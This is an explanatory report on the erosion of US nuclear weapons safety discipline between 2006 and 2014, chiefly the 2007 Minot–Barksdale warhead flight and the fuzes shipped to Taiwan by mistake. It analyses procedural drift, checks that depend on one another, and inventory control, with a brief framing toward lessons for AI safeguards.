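# The erosion of safety discipline in US nuclear forces, 2006–2014, and its lessons for AI safeguards

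## What nuclear surety means and who kept it

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. It covers the design of the warhead, the locks and guards around it, the screening of everyone who comes near it, and extensive written procedures for moving, storing and repairing it. Between 2006 and 2014, the Air Force, the Navy and the supply system behind them publicly failed at this work, or at related training, several times. No weapon detonated, but investigators found people skipping required steps and cheating on tests. Their public reports describe in detail how a cautious organization loses its discipline. AI developers face a related problem because many of their safeguards also depend on people carrying out dull checks through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

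The main events were these:

- 2006: The Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organization, ships four classified Minuteman nose-cone components to Taiwan, which had ordered helicopter batteries.
- 30 August 2007: A B-52 bomber flies six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, to Barksdale Air Force Base, Louisiana. Its crew believes that the missiles carry no warheads.
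- March 2008: The Pentagon learns what it sent to Taiwan.
- June 2008: Defense Secretary Robert Gates obtains the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its top general.
- August 2009: The Air Force activates Global Strike Command, which reunites its bombers and land-based missiles.
- January 2014: The Air Force discloses that launch officers, who stand watch over nuclear missiles underground, cheated on proficiency tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base, Montana.
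- February 2014: The Navy discloses cheating among reactor instructors at its training site in Charleston, South Carolina.
- June 2014: An independent review team reports to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel on the state of the nuclear forces. He announces reforms in November.

### Surety, reliability and readiness

The Department of Defense's *DOD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that binds every part of the department, gives the current official definition of surety. The term covers all the department's rules and actions to keep a weapon free of incidents and unauthorized detonation, and to stop its effectiveness from declining, from the stockpile to the target. The instruction sets four standards. First, the department must prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield. Second, it must prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing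 a weapon without proper orders. Third, it must prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release. Fourth, it must prevent unauthorized physical or digital access that could lead to any of these events or to the loss of a weapon. The glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it won't happen.

The term "surety" was less settled during these years. The directive in force in 2007, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program* (1996), had only "safety" in its title. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) had "surety" in its title instead. People in the field had used the term long before that, but the department's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, states in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of it.

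Insiders shorten this to the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Reliability is the "always" half, the probability that a weapon performs as designed. Safety belongs to the "never" half, and engineers working on it study how things fail. They prefer passive devices. A strong link, for instance, keeps electrical energy away from the firing system until it receives a unique coded signal. A weak link beside it must be intact for the weapon to detonate, and it is designed to break at a lower level of heat or shock than the strong link, so a fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the strong link. The design rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. They give no figure for the chance that a crew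 skips a check, and the failures of 2006 to 2014 were human failures of that kind.

Readiness, the force's ability to generate its weapons and deliver them on time, is also separate. Before 1992 a readiness inspection of a bomber wing meant preparing the whole unit against the clock, taking off, refueling in the air, navigating to a target and flying a scored simulated attack. A wing could do all that quickly with poor custody records, or keep immaculate records and be too slow to matter in a war. The official definition of surety partly overlaps with readiness because it includes "weapon effectiveness", and inspectors did not fully separate the two either.

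Ordinary workplace safety protects workers and counts injuries, and by that measure nothing went wrong on the flight from Minot. Surety also has to deal with deliberate acts, including those of trusted insiders. Under a U.S. Air Force instruction on the surety program, a service member who breaches certain provisions violates military law. U.S. Air Force doctrine also holds that both adversaries and allies should be highly confident that the service can secure its weapons, because the credibility of deterrence depends partly on that confidence.

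### The forces and their suppliers

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, counted three bomber wings, three missile wings and 20 submarine crews in its 2008 study *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces*. A wing is the Air Force's main unit at a base. Two of the bomber wings flew the B-52, from Minot and Barksdale, and the third flew the B-2 from Whiteman in Missouri. The B-52 carried its cruise missiles on racks called pylons, one under each wing of the aircraft, with six missiles on each pylon.

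The missile wings were at Malmstrom, Minot and F. E. Warren in Wyoming. Each had 150 Minuteman III missiles after Malmstrom gave up a squadron of 50 in 2008. The silos lie far apart across open country, so maintenance crews drive warheads along public roads, while pairs of launch officers monitor the missiles from buried control centers. Minot is the only base with both bombers and missiles, and the *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (Department of Defense, 2014) treated it as a special case. Until June 1992, Strategic Air Command controlled both the bombers and the missiles.

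The Navy's ballistic-missile submarines sail from Bangor in Washington State and Kings Bay in Georgia. Its school at Charleston, which belongs to a different part of the service, trains the sailors who run the reactors on nuclear-powered ships. Operating a reactor does not involve handling weapons, so the cheating there was a failure of nuclear discipline in a related field and only loosely a failure of weapons surety.

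Depots and warehouses support the operating units. They include Hill Air Force Base in Utah, which supports the Minuteman, and the storage sites of the Defense Logistics Agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, designs and builds the warheads and transports them to and from the military. The handbook assigns custody to the Defense Department for most of a weapon's life. Custody means responsibility for controlling access to a weapon or its components, as well as their transfer and movement, so it applies in warehouses as well as at bomber bases.

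### The daily practices

The handbook calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. The rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to catch the other in a mistake or an unauthorized act.

The pair follows a checklist or technical manual step by step. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction permits no deviation from established procedures except in an emergency, so their wording matters. The Defense Science Board heard widespread complaints about it. In the early 1990s the Air Force had replaced its regulations with "instructions" that tended to state what crews must accomplish but not how. The board thought this might suit other fields but found it wrong for nuclear weapons work, which leaves little room for error. Inspectors and supervisors had ended up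 arguing about what the text required.

Custody records document each transfer of a weapon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how cruise missiles move from storage to an aircraft. A breakout crew opens the storage structure and verifies what each missile carries. A convoy crew verifies this again and tows the missiles, mounted on a pylon, to the aircraft, where the crew chief and then the aircrew also check them. Traditionally, each handover also required a signature against serial numbers. The bomber wings had stopped this practice by 2007, though the missile wings still followed it.

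Suppose each of the four crews in such a chain overlooks a wrong payload one time in a hundred. If every crew checks the payload independently, all four will miss the error one time in a hundred million. If the last three trust the first, the error will get through one time in a hundred, and the completed checklist will look the same in both cases.

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) determines who may do this work. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which replaced a June 2006 regulation, divides jobs into two classes. "Critical" positions combine access with technical knowledge, and are held by bomber pilots, missile crews and technicians who could damage a weapon or cause an unauthorized launch. Crane operators and many guards hold "controlled" positions, which involve access without that knowledge. Candidates for either go through a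 background investigation, a review of medical and personnel files, drug testing and an interview with the certifying official, who must judge their integrity and emotional stability, and whether they have a positive attitude toward nuclear duty.

Screening continues after that. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, from a new prescription to a drinking problem. The certifying official can suspend someone for three months, extend the suspension to a year, or begin decertification, which goes on the person's permanent record. The PRP also protects the two-person rule by barring two people with only interim certification from being paired with each other.

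By 2014 the independent reviewers thought the program had become a largely administrative burden. Even with better administration, it would be poorly suited to catching a habit that a whole crew shares, because it examines individuals one at a time and depends on peers to report what they see. Missile crews are in the critical class, so the officers who cheated at Malmstrom were among the most heavily screened people in the armed forces.

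### Inspections and the accident scale

A nuclear surety inspection tests whether a unit can do its assigned nuclear work safely, securely and in compliance with the directives. The Air Force definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2017) covers the whole handling cycle, from receiving and storing a weapon to loading it and rendering it safe. In 2008 the Air Force inspected units every 18 months, using 65 to 80 inspectors over six to eight days. The Navy used 12 to 15 inspectors over three or four days to examine a single submarine crew. The Air Force graded units either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Every five years a team from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body outside the services, inspected an Air Force unit alongside the Air Force's own team, but only the Air Force's grade counted.

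The Defense Science Board questioned how well these inspections worked. Between September 2007 and April 2008, just after the Minot flight, when inspectors should have been at their most alert, units passed 20 of 21 inspections, but the outside team judged five of those units unsatisfactory. The board, which had found confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after the flight, called the pass rate "somewhat incredible". Earlier inspections had regularly covered every stage that went wrong at Minot, from the opening of the storage structure to the aircrew's acceptance of the load, but the board found no mention of the faulty practices in their reports.

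Surety inspections suffered partly because inspectors also had to test readiness. Bomber units had no readiness inspections from 1992 to 1996, and only one every three years afterwards. Air Combat Command, which then ran the bombers, filled the gap by adding readiness exercises to the surety inspection, but without the time pressure that made them worthwhile. The board concluded that, as a result, neither type of inspection served its purpose properly.

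Leniency was only part of the problem. Inspections can evidently be strict about small details and still miss a change in how crews hand over warheads. In May 2008, Minot's bomb wing received an overall unsatisfactory grade after a ten-day inspection, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Meltdown* gave improper tire pressure on a transport vehicle as an example of how minute the checks were.

When something goes wrong, the services classify it with code words. A Broken Arrow is an accident involving a nuclear weapon that creates no risk of nuclear war, and a NUCFLASH is one that might create such a risk. An Empty Quiver is the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or component, according to *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*. A Bent Spear is a significant incident short of an accident, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* put the Minot flight in this class.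 Dull Sword covers minor events. The Black Vault's *Dull Sword Incidents*, a page in an archive of declassified documents, notes that the term can apply even to a mishap with a nuclear-capable vehicle that has no nuclear weapon aboard.

Under an older U.S. Air Force policy, headquarters measured compliance by counting deviations from a baseline of zero accidents, incidents and rule violations. This measure is weak because serious events are so rare that their count is zero in most years, whether crews are careful or lucky, and the count of minor events depends on people reporting themselves.

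Definitions also change. In the 2024 Department of Defense instruction, "nuclear weapon incident" covers only intentional acts with a suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist behind them. The Minot flight was unintentional, so the term would not cover it today, but the flight would still breach the instruction's rule against departing from procedure.

### What "culture" can mean here

Investigators of these failures often used the word "culture". It is most useful in a narrow sense, to mean what people do when nobody checks and what they believe their superiors reward. These can differ. A launch officer may follow every step of a checklist with nobody checking, because he takes pride in the work, and also believe that only a perfect test score will get him promoted.

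Neither is easy to measure. An inspection shows how a unit behaves in front of several dozen inspectors. Senior leaders also have numbers such as submarines on patrol and missiles on alert, but the 2014 reviewers for the Department of Defense found that these obscured the force's condition, because crews met the targets "no matter what" and took on the strain themselves. The reviewers also repeatedly saw staffing figures that showed units at 100 percent of authorized strength, while people in those units described a shortage of qualified colleagues.

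The reviewers visited bases and interviewed people there. They gave perceptions as much weight as facts, reasoning that "attitudes and beliefs drive behavior". This is a sensible way to learn what people think is rewarded, but one round of interviews in 2014, after a scandal, cannot show whether attitudes had worsened since 2006 or had been poor all along. The Federation of American Scientists reported that from 2017 the Pentagon classified even the pass or fail grades of nuclear inspections, which outsiders had previously been able to see.

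The best evidence of how people behave when unobserved comes from investigators who, after something went wrong, reconstructed an ordinary working day crew by crew. This evidence is also biased, because people rarely reconstruct a day on which everyone did the checks.

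## Drift from written procedure in the 2007 flight from Minot to Barksdale

Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, which the Air Force has released with redactions, is the fullest account of the Minot flight. The head of Air Combat Command appointed Raaberg the day after the flight, and Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses that September. The Defense Science Board then asked other crews how they did the same work. Comparing the two accounts helps separate errors specific to that week from drift, in which daily practice gradually moves away from written procedure through changes that make sense locally.

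### How the wrong pylon got onto the schedule

The Air Force was withdrawing its Advanced Cruise Missiles from Minot. Technicians replaced the warheads with inert payloads, and B-52s carried the missiles to Barksdale, 12 at a time. Raaberg records that these "tactical ferry" flights would take 8 months to move the missiles, compared with 24 months by ground, and would save $1.6 million. The 30 August flight was the sixth of 12 flights, according to a press digest from the U.S. Department of Defense (2007).

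The original plan paired pylons G2377 and G2203. In mid-August, after an officer had signed the week's schedule, supervisors in the weapons maintenance shop replaced G2203 with G2358, which had parts closer to their expiry dates. Technicians prepared G2358 for the flight, while G2203 stayed in storage with six live warheads. Raaberg found no document approving the change.

The munitions squadron in effect had two schedules. Its schedulers entered the swap in the detailed task list behind the printed schedule but didn't correct the PowerPoint slides that supervisors used in meetings. Everyone worked from the slides, which a very junior airman prepared. Supervisors came to the meetings with blank notebooks, and even the squadron commander ignored the printed schedule.

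On 22 August the slides for the following week again listed G2203 and G2377. Nobody noticed the error, and it entered the wing's official schedule. Supervisors rushed through the next day's meeting because the building was about to lose power. One of them wrote down the two pylon numbers and later copied them onto a whiteboard in the handling section. By 29 August, moving the live pylon was a scheduled task.

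Raaberg thought two people in the squadron knew the true state of the pylons and could have stopped this. One was the production superintendent, who was about to retire and missed the most important meetings of those weeks. He had warned his superiors that his replacement wasn't up to the job, but they had not found anyone else. The other was the chief of the maintenance bay, who did raise the alarm.

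### From the storage structure to the aircraft

At 8:20 a.m. on 29 August, a handling team opened the first storage structure and took out pylon G2377, whose missiles carried the correct inert payloads. At 8:49 the team opened a second structure, which held G2203 and four other pylons. The rules required the team to check every missile in the structure before doing anything else. To identify a payload, someone had to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. The Defense Science Board estimated that the check should take about 45 minutes. G2203 left the structure at 9:12, 23 minutes after the team opened it.

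Raaberg concluded that the team may have looked for damage and fuel leaks but had not done the full check. One airman said he had told two colleagues to inspect G2203. One of the two, who was new to the job, denied this, and Raaberg believed him.

Each tow driver then had to verify the payload before hitching up his trailer. The driver of G2377 admitted that he knowingly skipped this step because he was sure his missiles were inert. By one account, the driver of G2203 had seen nobody with a flashlight or a checklist, so he asked whether it was "good to go" and a colleague said yes. Raaberg found no credible evidence that anyone had verified the payload for either driver. Under the written procedure, the breakout crew and the convoy crew provide two separate checks, but at Minot one small team working in the same structure did both jobs.

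G2377 had a paper sign on each side reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE". G2203 had no sign, and the difference is visible in surveillance photographs of the passing trailers. Raaberg called the team's failure to notice this "simply baffling". The failure is easier to understand because the signs marked the harmless missiles, so the only outward warning of live warheads was the absence of a sign.

While the team was still at the structures, the bay chief learned by phone that it was collecting G2203. She told the assistant head of the handling section that this pylon had never been through her shop and was not ready, and he promised to call her back. He couldn't find G2203 on a schedule on a shared drive, so he called the team, and a man there told him he had the wrong schedule. The assistant head then checked another schedule and the whiteboard. Both repeated the original error by listing G2203,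 and he let the move go ahead without calling the bay chief back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if the two had talked again.

The munitions control center also had to approve the move. Its tracking software showed that G2203 carried warheads, but the controller gave permission without looking at it. He said controllers did not usually check, and his supervisor admitted never training them to.

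The drivers left both pylons in front of the bomber and did not return. According to the Defense Science Board, the crew chief was required to verify the payloads before accepting them but did not. The legible parts of Raaberg's report do not mention this duty. The loading crew attached the pylons to the wings and confirmed that each missile was in its safe setting, but its manuals did not require it to identify the payloads.

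### The flight and the discovery

The crew from Barksdale came to the aircraft early on 30 August. The crew's radar navigator was required to check all 12 missiles but looked at only one, on the pylon with the inert payloads. The Sun Journal reported that a flight officer then signed a manifest listing a dozen unarmed missiles.

The bomber landed at Barksdale around 11:30 a.m. and stood on the ramp for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. The Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight* reports that a ground crew began removing the missiles at 8:30 p.m. and a second crew arrived with trucks 15 minutes later. A member of the second crew noticed something unusual, and a supervisor examined the missiles and ordered his people to secure them. By then it was 10 p.m., more than 36 hours after the warheads had left storage. Officers at Barksdale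 immediately alerted the Pentagon's command center. Defense Secretary Robert Gates learned of the incident early on 31 August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Taking Stock of Nukes*.

The Barksdale transport crew had as much reason as anyone at Minot to expect inert missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, the crew found the nuclear warheads because it followed the proper procedure. This is good evidence that the written check worked and that an ordinary crew could carry it out at the end of a routine day.

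### Drift, slips and violations

A slip is a one-off error by someone trying to follow the procedure. A knowing violation occurs when someone skips a step they know the rules require. Drift occurs when a group's normal way of working moves away from the rules and newcomers learn the altered version as the job. To tell the three apart, it helps to establish whether the person knew of the requirement and whether colleagues would have done the same.

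The Defense Science Board found several changes of this kind at the B-52 bases, each with an understandable reason:

- **Towing.** Crews had begun hitching up trailers while the 45-minute check was still under way, which saved time.
- **Markings.** Crews had once put placards on several sides of an inert pylon and orange cones around it. The board could find no directive that said exactly what markings to use, and at Minot they shrank to a sheet of paper.
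- **Custody.** The bomber wings had dropped the signed handovers that the missile wings kept. People explained to the board that bomber weapons moved only within a base, for exercises, while missile warheads traveled to distant silos.
- **Wording.** Checklists told crews to "verify which payload is installed", and some crew members did not think this required a physical look.

The aircrew's habits had changed in a similar way. Some leaders at Barksdale told Raaberg that a culture of "spot checking" missiles had formed in the squadron. Instructors at the B-52 training school assumed that crews learned nuclear procedures after graduating, while the squadron's trainers assumed that the school had already taught new crews how to inspect a weapon. Nobody on the crew that flew from Minot had ever touched a real cruise missile.

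Neither investigation sorts the failures into these categories. The table does so on the evidence they collected.

| Failure | Best classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The slides omitted the change of pylon | Slip, made dangerous by drift | A supervisor failed to pass on the change, but the whole squadron had stopped using the printed schedule |
| The team hitched up trailers before finishing the status check | Drift | Crews had made this their usual method |
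| Nobody read the payload labels on G2203 | Unclear | The accounts conflict, and two airmen declined to give statements |
| The driver of G2377 skipped his check | Knowing violation | He admitted that he knew of the step |
| The assistant head of handling did not call the bay chief back | Slip | He tried to resolve the conflict but trusted records that shared one error |
| The controller did not consult the tracking software | Drift | His supervisor had never trained controllers to do it |
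| The crew chief did not verify the payloads | Probably drift | Signed handovers had ended, and crews were confused about the rules |
| The navigator checked one missile of 12 | Drift, with a further shortcut | Spot checks were common, but most witnesses said that even these had to cover both pylons |
| Barksdale sent crew members who lacked the required nuclear qualification | Mixed | Few people had read the order, but one supervisor had read it, thought it too strict and did not ensure compliance |

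Several of these cases overlap. The driver who admitted a knowing violation had skipped the check on the pylon that was in fact inert, so his omission did no harm. Other witnesses said that drivers often skipped their own check when someone else had done it, so his colleagues probably accepted this kind of violation. Once a shortcut is common, people who take it may know what the manual requires and still not feel that they are doing anything wrong.

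The Air Force presented the flight as a local failure. In *DOD Briefing on B-52 Munitions and the 'Bent Spear' Incident*, Newton (2007) told reporters that it was an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen, and that the procedures were sound. Arms Control Wonk's *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007) reproduced an Air Force background paper that listed five procedural errors. One was that a driver began loading before the inspection was complete, but the Defense Science Board found that this was established practice. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator John Warner pointed out that the finding of an isolated event seemed at odds with the finding of long-term decline.

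Both findings can be partly true. The confusion over the pylons came from a particular sequence of meetings, absences and uncorrected slides. Crews missed checks mostly out of habit, and the best evidence is that crews with no part in the event described similar habits. The board does not say how many crews worked this way, so it's hard to say how far the habits had spread.

### What a trusted first check does to the other three

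The American Prospect's *The Minot Incident* quotes a former White House official who described the event as "faults that never were to line up on a single day". Expecting the faults never to line up would be reasonable if the checks were independent. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens when the later groups trust the first most of the time.

Suppose that a live pylon enters the chain by mistake, and that a group that actually looks will miss the warheads 1 time in 20. If four groups all look, and their errors are independent, the chance that every group misses them is

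(1/20)⁴ = 1/160,000.

Now suppose that the first group always looks, but each later group skips the look 9 times in 10 because it trusts the first. A later group misses the warheads every time it skips, and 1 time in 20 when it looks. Its total chance of missing them is

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.905.

The chance that all four groups miss them is then

0.05 × 0.905³ ≈ 0.037, or about 1 in 27.

This is almost 6,000 times worse, although the written procedure hasn't changed. Adding a fifth group with the same habit would improve the odds only from 1 in 27 to 1 in 30. Persuading one of the three later groups to look every time would improve them to about 1 in 490.

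Minot was worse than this example in one respect, because the first group does not seem to have looked properly either. If it also skips the check 9 times in 10, all four groups will miss the warheads about two times in three. This calculation still assumes that each group decides independently whether to skip, but at Minot they shared a reason to skip, because everyone believed this was a ferry flight of inert missiles.

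Nobody measured the real rates, but the example helps explain why people could skip the check for years without noticing the risk. When the payload is correct, a crew that skips the check gets the same result as one that does it, and finishes earlier.

### Why inspections missed the drift

Raaberg reviewed the inspection reports back to 1996 and found no sign of a gradual decline. Minot's bomb wing had passed six surety inspections and failed one, in 2003. It had also earned high grades on four tests of its readiness for nuclear war. Barksdale's wing had a worse record, including a failure in 2005 partly over weapons loading and control of entry to storage. Yet a Barksdale ground crew found the warheads, so the grades were a poor guide to who would do the check in routine work.

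Units knew when inspectors were coming, with as much as 18 months' notice, according to an internal Air Force review led by Major General Polly Peyer. Commanders used the time to pick their best people and equipment. Raaberg likewise wrote in his report that units trained an "A Team" to meet the inspectors and kept a "B Team" out of sight. But he later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his own review of past inspections had found no evidence of such cherry-picking, so his position is not entirely clear. Unit leaders split almost evenly when Peyer's team asked them whether inspection results reflected what a unit could do.

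Readiness tests had also become narrow. Some required a wing to prepare only one aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, so few crews had to show their skills. Retired General Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told the committee that the inspectors had done what their leaders asked. The tests those leaders asked for were not demanding enough to expose the weaknesses.

Vague rules probably made the drift harder for inspectors to catch. If no directive specifies how to mark an inert pylon, an inspector cannot easily fail a unit for using a sheet of paper. Nor can an inspector easily fail a unit for not looking through the window if the directive only requires it to "verify". Inspectors who compare practice with the written rule will tend to miss drift that the rule does not clearly forbid.

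On 25 June 2007, quality assurance staff at Minot gave a two-person handling crew a surprise evaluation, and the crew failed on its procedures for entering storage and checking missiles. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on 29 August. Raaberg called the failed evaluation the only "sliver" of a trend he could find. It is only one result, but it concerned the same check that the team failed to carry out two months later. It seems more informative than six satisfactory grades from inspections that everyone had prepared for.

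### Punishments and new rules

The Air Force dismissed the commander of Minot's munitions squadron within days. In October it removed Colonel Bruce Emig, who commanded the bomb wing, along with Minot's chief munitions officer and an operations officer at Barksdale. It also suspended the remaining ferry flights. By February 2008 it had removed seven leaders in all, according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Raaberg estimated that about 25 people had failed in their duties, roughly 10 of them in handling and checking the missiles and the rest in scheduling. The Air Force punished 13 people under military law. It had temporarily barred 90 from nuclear work while it established who was involved. Drug tests on staff from both bases were all negative.

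*The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reported that Minot's bomb wing lost its nuclear certification and regained it after passing an inspection in March 2008. By then the Air Force had rewritten its instruction on nuclear weapons maintenance to ban storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same structure and to tighten the rules on custody and movement. Raaberg noted that mixed storage went back to Strategic Air Command, which had regularly stored live and inert missiles together as long as crews clearly separated and marked them.

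The investigators wanted further controls. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed transfers by serial number for every nuclear-capable missile, whatever it was thought to contain, and letting only the wing commander approve moving one out of the storage area. Raaberg proposed a single schedule that nobody could change without two commanders' approval. He also wanted a standard placard that no one could easily remove without a work order, an inspection of every missile by two weapons-qualified people before a flight, and a radiation detector passed over any missile leaving the storage area.

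These measures differ in how much they depend on the crew's beliefs. A radiation detector, if someone uses it, can pick up a warhead even when everyone present is certain that the missile is empty. Separate storage makes it harder to collect the wrong pylon. A signature makes someone answerable but is weaker protection. The flight officer at Minot signed for 12 unarmed missiles after glancing at one side of the aircraft.

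### How dangerous the flight was

Air Force officials said that the weapons had never left the custody of airmen and that nothing unsafe had happened. But Truthdig's *MIA Nuke Case Sparks Security Concerns* quotes an interview in which retired General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, said that he had worked with nuclear weapons since 1966 and knew of no more disturbing incident.

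Some of this disagreement came from treating several dangers as one. The risk of a nuclear explosion was extremely small. The crew never supplied power to the missiles in flight and, Raaberg found, could not have armed or launched them. But in an emergency the crew could have jettisoned the missiles, or a whole pylon, without knowing they were dropping warheads.

Senator Carl Levin pressed Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell on this point at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. Darnell first agreed that the public would not have been in danger if the weapons had fallen. Asked whether an impact could release plutonium, he said he did not know. Welch said a release would require the warhead's conventional explosive to detonate, which he thought very unlikely. Levin's side pointed to a 1966 collision over Spain, when the explosive in two bombs did detonate and scattered plutonium over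 a wide area. The Air Force replied in writing that the W80 warheads on the Minot flight used a newer explosive, designed to resist fire and impact. It put the chance of a release through crushing or puncture in an aircraft accident at "very small, albeit not zero".

The officials' case was weaker on security. A bomber with nuclear weapons aboard normally gets extra guards, and Darnell conceded that this one had none at Minot. The missiles stayed there overnight without them because nobody knew that they were needed. Welch explained that the guards mattered because someone with access to a warhead could deliberately detonate its conventional explosive and spread plutonium. There is no sign that anyone tried to reach the aircraft. As the Air Force said, airmen had physical custody of the warheads throughout, but for a day and a half none of them knew that they had warheads in their custody.

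## Control of parts and the fuzes mistakenly sent to Taiwan

The Air Force lost track of four classified missile parts for three years, from March 2005 to March 2008, compared with a day and a half for the Minot warheads. The parts were in Taiwan for nearly 17 months of that time.

The parts were forward section assemblies for the Mk-12, a reentry vehicle that carries warheads on the Minuteman III. Each contains a fuze that sends an electrical signal to trigger the warhead at the right height above its target. The fuzes hold no fissile material, but their design remained classified because the Mk-12 was still in service, according to the Arms Control Association.

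Gates asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's reactor program, to investigate. *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008) traced the parts through the Air Force, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Army. Lewis published a redacted copy in *Donald Report* after obtaining it under freedom of information law. The redactions cover the entries for March 2005, so the public still can't see exactly how the records came to list four fuzes as four batteries.

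### From Wyoming to Tainan

In March 2005, F. E. Warren sent the four assemblies to a warehouse at Hill, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*. The Defense Logistics Agency ran the warehouse through a contractor, EG&G. Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne later told reporters that the parts had gone into unclassified storage although the site had classified storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

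Donald found several weaknesses that made such a mistake likely. The agency required staff to open any container that arrived without a stock number on the outside, but the contractor's staff did not. The Air Force reused shipping containers without covering the old markings. In 2008 Donald's team still found forward section assemblies in containers labeled with the stock number of an empty barrel, or with the number of a packaging instruction, which looks much like a stock number.

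Two other controls had failed. The agency had set up separate delivery addresses for classified and unclassified goods in the 1990s, but the Air Force's item managers never entered the classified address for these parts. The warehouse also received advance notices of classified shipments, but staff did not keep them in date order or remove them when the goods arrived, so it was hard to tell from the file that something was missing.

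On 16 June 2006 the warehouse received an order from Taiwan for four helicopter batteries, and it began the shipment on 1 August. Three containers reached an aviation depot at Tainan on 25 October and the fourth on 9 November. Dawn reported that the fuzes do not look like helicopter batteries, so whoever filled the order probably never looked inside.

### How Taiwan's complaint went astray

A customer who receives the wrong goods from the US military files a supply discrepancy report. The Defense Logistics Agency received one for this shipment in January 2007. The Army command that handles foreign sales took no further action until 5 June, when it filed an electronic follow-up later than its own rules allowed. The agency left the case open until March 2008 and in the meantime authorized disposal of the goods without first establishing what they were. If anyone had acted on that authorization,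 classified nuclear missile parts could have been thrown away or sold.

US officials assumed until 20 March 2008 that they were dealing with the wrong type of battery, according to the Arms Control Association. Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, said of the early messages that "we thought we were hearing one thing" (press report reposted by Infowarrior as *Pentagon Admits Mistaken Shipment of Missile Fuses*). The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, secured the parts on 21 March, and the parts were back at Hill four days later.

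Taiwan's accounts conflict. *Taiwan returns missile components to U.S., MND confirms* cites a defense ministry statement that the military discovered the mistake only when the army inspected the shipment in March 2008. A military spokeswoman said Taiwan had told the Americans as soon as the goods arrived. The discrepancy report of January 2007 shows that someone complained more than a year before the inspection. The ministry could still be partly right if the first complaint was only that these were not the batteries Taiwan had ordered.

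That would also help explain the delay. Everyone who handled the complaint was working from a record that showed an order for batteries, and sending the wrong battery is a common, inexpensive mistake that can wait to be fixed.

### Positive control

Positive control means knowing where each item is without relying on a record that may be wrong. Donald concluded that the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency had relied solely on the supply system to track items, and had also failed to follow the system's procedures. Better compliance could have prevented the original error, and a second, independent system could have caught it afterwards.

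If a clerk counts the boxes labeled as batteries and compares the total with the stock record, the two will agree even if four of the boxes contain fuzes, because the label and the record come from the same mistake. Repeating the count every quarter would not reveal the error. Dawn reported that the military had to account for such fuzes quarterly, which implies about a dozen counts in the three years. Checking for each fuze on a list should have shown that four were missing.

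| Check | Would it have exposed the error? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Count labeled boxes against the stock record | No, because both were wrong in the same way | This was all the supply system needed to show a correct balance |
| Open unmarked containers on arrival | Yes, at once | The contractor's staff did not do it consistently |
| Match notices of classified shipments to arrivals | Yes, within weeks | The file was too disordered |
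| Track each part by serial number | Yes, when a number failed to arrive | The Air Force had given up its central tracking system |
| Compare all parts made with those used and those left | Yes, with complete records | The records were incomplete |
| Investigate the customer's complaint | Yes, if someone identified the goods | The agency authorized disposal without doing so |

Until the late 1990s the Air Force managed nuclear-related items separately. Specialists at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio handled 11,796 kinds of them, including these assemblies. They had their own warehouses and a central database that tracked receipts and issues by serial number. In 1995 a base-closure commission recommended closing the center, and the Air Force spread its work among other depots. A memorandum of July 1999 abolished the special category and moved the items into general supply. In an October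 2001 message, Air Force Space Command told the missile bases to turn over any stocks their munitions accounting officers still held.

Donald thought the commands had made these decisions one by one without understanding their combined effect. He accepted that the ordinary supply system could have protected the parts if people had made no mistakes. But according to DefenceTalk, Gates said the system's procedures were meant for moving large amounts of low-value material. With such material, an occasional wrong box does little harm, and counting every battery twice would waste money.

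EG&G advertised that the warehouse made one error in classified shipments per 180,000 transactions, based on the discrepancy reports it received. In 2005 Air Force auditors found that bases failed to file these reports 61 percent of the time. If the same was true of EG&G's customers, the real error rate was about one in 70,000 (180,000 × 0.39). Even that estimate is too low, because customers can report only the errors they notice.

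### The missing totals and the earlier audits

In principle the Air Force could have found the loss by arithmetic:

parts made − parts expended − parts disposed of = parts on hand.

If the right side of this equation is four short, four parts are missing. Donald found that the Air Force had incomplete records for every term and could not give an exact count of its forward section assemblies. Nobody can detect a shortfall of four when each total is uncertain by even a few units. In May 2008 Gates ordered the Air Force to reconstruct the inventory from the number of units it had acquired and expended.

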